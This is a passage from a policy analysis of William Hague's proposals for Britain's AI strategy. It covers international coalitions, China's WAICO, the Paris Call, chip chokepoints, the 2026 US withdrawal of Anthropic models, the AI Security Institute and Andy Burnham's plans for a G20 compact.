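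Members of the broader coalition could probably agree on preventing accidents and terrorism, but they would find it much harder to agree on surveillance or censorship. As Foreign Secretary, Hague insisted on the free flow of information online and opposed Russia and China over it, but his plan for AI contains no comparable demand.

### China's organisation and the Paris Call

China is building a coalition of its own. On 17 July 2026, as Chatham House reported, Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation". He promised that China would use a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to work with Southeast Asian, African and Latin American countries. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links WAICO to China's wider ambition to set the rules for AI as Chinese models catch up with American ones.

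*Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the organisation's message as being that every country should have access to AI, development should have priority alongside safety, and coordination should stay close to the United Nations. This could appeal to countries that have no advanced models. Under Hague's norms, such countries would be expected to show restraint but would get little in return. Beijing, in emphasising the UN, also sounds closer to the 2023 foreword than Hague does now, although the safeguards it wants may be very different.

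The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is much closer to what Hague recommends. It was agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six signatory countries, but the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

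The signatories promised common methods for evaluating frontier models and faster sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers committed to having ways to shut down their models, including during training. They agreed to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

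OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, some of the most advanced American developers, signed the Call even though neither leading power did. Their support seems to make it less marginal than the absence of both powers would suggest. Hague looks for concentration among countries, but in AI it may be at least as useful to look for it among companies. Google and Meta did not sign, however, and neither did any Chinese developer.

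### A hotline to Beijing

In a speech at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, argued for dealing directly with China. *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (Holden, 2026) reports that she said mechanisms were urgently needed to keep AI's capabilities from surging beyond human control. She described China as a challenge to British security, but thought the two countries could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing, and the principle that humans must remain in control. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that she also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release, saying that released models "cannot be recalled".

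Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) points out that the MI6 chief, Blaise Metreweli, announced no agreement or timetable. China and Britain had both backed the declaration of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which called for international cooperation but set up no hotline. Metreweli also said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to push for a global agreement on AI, according to Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026). Such an agreement sounds more like the UN framework Hague supported in 2023 than the norms he prefers now, unless it turns out to be voluntary.

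A hotline avoids most of his objections to a treaty. It does not limit what either country can build, so Britain would not restrict its own AI development by agreeing to one, and both sides gain if a quick call stops them from mistaking an accident for an attack. The collision warnings that NASA and China exchange work in much the same way. But AI incidents are more embarrassing than a stray satellite, and a government that wanted to hide an incident could decide not to call.

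## Where Britain should stand between the United States, the EU and China

Hague bases his advice to Britain on the argument, made in his April 2026 speech, that the states which lead in creating a technology "inevitably" have more say over how the world regulates it. He says American dominance of social media is a key reason why no international rules protect its vulnerable users. Weakness in one field can also weaken a country's position in another. He thinks Europe found it harder to resist Donald Trump's tariffs because it depends on America for defence.

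Hague's "inevitably" is too strong. The EU doesn't lead in social media or AI, but American companies follow its rules because they want to sell to its 450 million people. Britain's market is much smaller, so Hague's argument applies better to Britain than to the EU.

### Syria and the will to enforce rules

Hague adds that agreements are worth little unless states have "the power and will" to uphold them. His example is Syria, where a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013. Eight days later the government, with Hague as Foreign Secretary, asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle, with a second vote to follow before British forces took part. MPs refused by 285 votes to 272. Hague says Britain's failure to act showed the world that it would no longer defend international law when someone crossed its red lines. He blames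 the decline of Britain's armed forces since the Cold War, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which he says weakened its will to intervene.

The vote is better evidence about Britain's will than about its power, because Britain had the aircraft and missiles to join a limited strike but the government could not win a majority for one. The loss of will did not last, as Britain joined American and French strikes on Syria in April 2018 after another chemical attack.

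Syria is also a poor guide to AI. Britain could have bombed a Syrian air base, but it has no comparable way to punish the United States or China for breaking an agreement on AI. Any power it has over them will probably have to come from supplying something they need, which is why the tech stack matters so much in Hague's plan.

### Between American and European regulation

In their June 2023 foreword, Blair and Hague wanted Britain to work with its allies on a model of regulation that would attract start-ups, talent and investment. They did not say whether the model should look more American or more European.

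The body of the report, which staff wrote, was more specific. It said that Britain "should broadly align with US regulatory standards" in the near term and "should diverge from EU regulation on AI". British companies could still choose to have their models assessed against EU standards in order to export. This exception reflects the EU's ability to shape AI rules through the size of its market, even though it does not lead in the technology.

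The staff objected to the EU's draft AI Act because critics had warned that its "one-size-fits-all" approach would entrench large firms and harm open-source developers. They also criticised the US government for spending only $1.73 billion on non-defence AI research in 2022, and feared it would come to rely on companies for the expertise it needed to regulate them. So they saw alignment with America as temporary. Britain would build its own expertise in a national laboratory, gather a coalition of countries around it, and perhaps move away from American standards later.

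The advice to align with America is harder to follow now than in 2023, when the American government at least had a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The advice to build British expertise has lasted better, since the UK government founded the AI Security Institute within months of the report.

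In their January 2025 commentary, Blair and Hague supported the AI Action Plan partly by pointing to what other countries were doing. China was spending tens of billions of dollars on new chips, South Korea was setting up a national computing centre, and the Emirati firm G42 was building data centres with American chips. They wrote that Britain would "fall far behind" without urgent action. They also thought that no country could have a strategy for growth or defence without using AI. They did not explain how more computing capacity would help Britain in its dealings with Washington or Beijing, a question Hague answered more fully in his 2026 speech.

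### Four strategies for a middle power

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published ten weeks before the speech, sets out four strategies. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge by buying from several suppliers.

Hague recommends three of these and leaves out alignment. Some leaders in Brussels want European companies to replace American ones in everything from cloud computing to AI models. Hague rejects this because businesses have warned that it would take far too long and cost too much. He would rather middle powers diversify their suppliers, which is a form of hedging, and share the cost of backing a developer such as Mistral or Cohere. He also wants them to specialise until they hold a "strategic stranglehold" over one niche.

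These strategies draw on the same money and skilled people. Chatham House advises countries that specialise to concentrate on one or two areas. Hedging requires engineers who can make systems from many suppliers work together, and it may make all of those suppliers' governments suspicious. Britain has limited means for this. By Chatham House's figures, private investment in AI in 2024 was $4.5 billion in Britain and $109.1 billion in the United States, about 24 times as much. China's total was $9.3 billion, excluding state spending.

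### Which chokepoint Britain could hold

A chokepoint gives a country leverage because customers would need years and a great deal of money to replace what it supplies. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures chips that companies such as Nvidia design. China's strength is in critical minerals, which chipmakers and many other industries need.

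Hague thinks ASML has given the Netherlands more influence over AI and semiconductors. But the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure, so the United States has also used the company as leverage. Ferguson says Taiwan's chips may prompt China to attack the island as well as the United States to protect it. China could use its minerals as leverage more freely because it is large enough to withstand retaliation. Larger countries may try to control a chokepoint held by a smaller one.

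The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) is an attempt to find British niches of this kind. Published on 8 June, it combines more than £1.1 billion of public and private investment and aims for "strategic leverage" in a few areas. The candidates include:

- chip design, where the Cambridge company Arm licenses technology found in many of the most advanced AI chips
- photonics, which uses light to move data or perform calculations
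- specialised chips for inference, made by young companies such as Fractile
- CHERI, a way of building security into a processor that can eliminate whole classes of software flaws

Arm comes closest to a chokepoint, but the Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2016, so the British government can't simply direct what it sells. Chatham House calls Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 a "cautionary tale" and recommends giving governments the power to block such sales. Public money does not guarantee British ownership either. Darling (2026) reported in *Who owns the future?* that Americans own over a third of the firms that the government's main AI fund supports.

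The other candidates are less certain. Photonics and inference chips are promising, but many companies abroad are working on them too. CHERI would do the most good if manufacturers everywhere adopted it, which would be hard to achieve if Britain threatened to withhold it.

The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, has said that Britain would earn $50 billion if it won 5% of the market for AI chips. That would be excellent for the economy, but customers could probably replace a supplier with 5% of the market, so Britain would not control a chokepoint.

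### When Washington withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. *UK Sovereign AI*, a guest article for the University of Bristol, pointed out that British firms had started building on one of the models and lost access overnight. It concluded that someone else has the power to cut off access.

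Hague had given his speech six weeks earlier, and he made no widely reported comment on the order. His advice to diversify would have helped only partly. A British company that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google would still have depended on the American government. To guard against such an order, it would have needed a supplier in another country or a model it could run itself.

The best argument for backing Mistral or Cohere is that they are based outside the United States and users would keep any open-weight models they release. But users also need computers to run them on. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies operate most of the rest through their own software. If they or their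 governments cut off access, the servers in Britain could become unusable.

Mistral and Cohere are also behind the leading American laboratories, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting said businesses could gain a good deal of independence by using open-weight and smaller specialist models, but a strategic dependency would remain as long as foreign companies controlled the most capable systems. On that view, a jointly backed developer would be a useful backup but not a full replacement for those systems.

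Hague does not say how joint backing would work. Chatham House notes that both companies already have substantial support from their home governments, so Britain would be joining a project that France or Canada regards as its own. Britain would want to know who decides which customers get priority when computing capacity is short. In the same speech, Hague complains that "French intransigence" kept Britain out of an EU defence loan scheme, and a partnership on Mistral would also depend on the French government.

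The Oxford Martin School researchers propose another way to share the cost, in which Britain would develop advanced AI with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea through a consortium modelled on CERN and Airbus. That would avoid favouring one country's company, but the partners would have to build an organisation almost from nothing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* also recommends binding agreements under which middle powers buy from one another's suppliers. This would give a company such as Cohere dependable revenue without governments having to run it.

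### Building AI or using it

Another objection is that Britain should worry less about building AI and more about using it. If AI resembles electricity, as Chinese planners believe, most of the benefit will go to countries whose hospitals, factories and offices adopt it widely, wherever the models come from. Britain is spending £200 million on adoption and £1.1 billion on hardware, according to The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware*. The hardware plan's main item, a £750 million supercomputer, is not due until 2030.

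This is a good argument about prosperity, and Hague might accept much of it, because he and Blair also wanted AI in public services. It is weaker on influence abroad. A country that relies on foreign AI for its hospitals and tax system has more to lose if a foreign government cuts off access. Wider adoption therefore makes a reserve supplier more important, though it does not require Britain to own a leading laboratory.

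### What Hague takes from the Gulf

Hague says Western countries "can learn a lot" from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He mentions the Emirati open model K2 Think, Saudi data centres, Saudi mineral deposits worth $2.5 trillion, and the UAE's role as a testing hub for vertical take-off aircraft. He admires both countries for choosing particular parts of the tech stack and investing heavily in them.

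Chatham House, by contrast, treats the UAE as its main example of alignment, because the country gave up hopes of full independence in return for American models and a large data centre. The UAE got good terms because it could offer money, energy and a useful location. The data centres in Hague's Saudi example also depend on America, because they use Nvidia chips, whose export Washington can restrict.

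Both governments can spend on a scale that Britain cannot easily match, and British energy is expensive. The lesson for Britain is to bargain before becoming dependent. It could offer its leading researchers, universities and experience in testing AI in exchange for guaranteed access to models. Chatham House recommends written agreements of this kind that specify when a partner may suspend access. Such an agreement might not have stopped the June order, but it would have given Britain grounds to ask for an exemption.

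### The AI Security Institute

Hague thinks technical strength can partly make up for failed diplomacy, and cites the AI Security Institute as an example. It studies how to stop terrorists from using models to design biological weapons, and how to keep a future superintelligent system in line with human values. If its methods work, developers anywhere can adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

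The institute may be Britain's best asset. Its budget is about eight times that of its American equivalent, which receives some $10 million a year, according to ABC News. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the institute tested the company's claims about the model's ability to find security flaws. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said the institute's analysis drew attention around the world and many countries wanted to work with it. Britain also chairs an international network of such institutes.

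But this influence comes from expertise and is different from ASML's leverage. Companies voluntarily let the institute test their models, so its access depends on their goodwill. If Britain threatened to withhold the institute's findings during a dispute, it would lose the trust that makes them valuable. The institute can inform governments and developers about a model, but it cannot make them act on the information.

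### Europe and China

Lofthouse reported that Hague, in his April 2025 lecture, said Britain needed to repair its relations with Europe, particularly on defence and security. A year later he still favoured closer defence cooperation but rejected the EU's hopes of replacing American technology. He seems to want Britain to stay close to Europe on defence while buying its technology more widely. Policies on defence and technology may be hard to separate, because armed forces increasingly rely on AI and cloud computing.

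Hague says much less in his speeches and forewords about how Britain should deal with China. He expects the American and Chinese economies to decouple and wants middle powers to hedge against both countries' dominance of AI. He does not say whether British companies should use Chinese open-weight models, or which kinds of Chinese investment the government should refuse. The 2023 report, written by staff, said Britain would have to engage with China directly, as it does on climate change, and seek a loose agreement on basic principles.

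The choice has become more pressing as Chinese AI models have improved. Using them would be a cheap way to reduce dependence on America, but Britain would have to rely on Chinese companies for the next version.

### British policy by December 2026

Kendall made a very similar argument at RUSI two days before Hague's speech. She said Britain should be "a keystone in the global tech architecture", an indispensable partner that reduces its dependence on others without trying to build everything itself. She also wanted more joint investment with middle powers, and said a new £500 million fund, Sovereign AI, would back British companies.

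She was warmer than Hague about the United States. She promised to keep to the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal and said that "stronger nations make for better allies", whereas Hague had called America an arsonist of the international order.

The June withdrawal put pressure on this approach. On 7 July the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access to technologies. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reports that the MPs called for an "over-arching plan" for technology sovereignty. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, concluded that Britain must do more to build a full tech stack, the goal Hague calls a fantasy. That same month, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology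 Committee*, Kendall said she would like Britain to have sovereign capability in technologies including frontier models. The £500 million fund could not pay for a frontier model, which would cost far more than a niche in chips.

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) agrees with Hague that independence is unattainable and that middle powers should form partnerships around complementary strengths. But *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, argued in October that Britain needs its own AI in case another country cuts off its supply. Hague's position lies between the two, because he wants Britain to own part of the AI stack and share the rest.

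Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in 2026, has put more weight on diplomacy. He told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" in drawing up a single set of global principles for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He cited Britain's alliance with America, its deepening ties with the EU and its work with China, India and Brazil.

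Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, when Britain will hold the group's presidency. The compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The government will seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Hague would probably like this sequence, since he fears rules that bind Britain while others ignore them. It also means Britain will ask other countries to accept safeguards it has not yet made law.

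Burnham's plan assumes that a country can shape rules because others trust it to mediate, an idea Hague's premise leaves little room for. Chatham House partly supports this idea, counting leadership in regulation among the strengths that can raise a middle power's standing. But a mediator needs both sides to want an agreement. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board, and Trump has already dismissed international guardrails. If he refuses to sign, Britain has no chokepoint it can use to change his mind.
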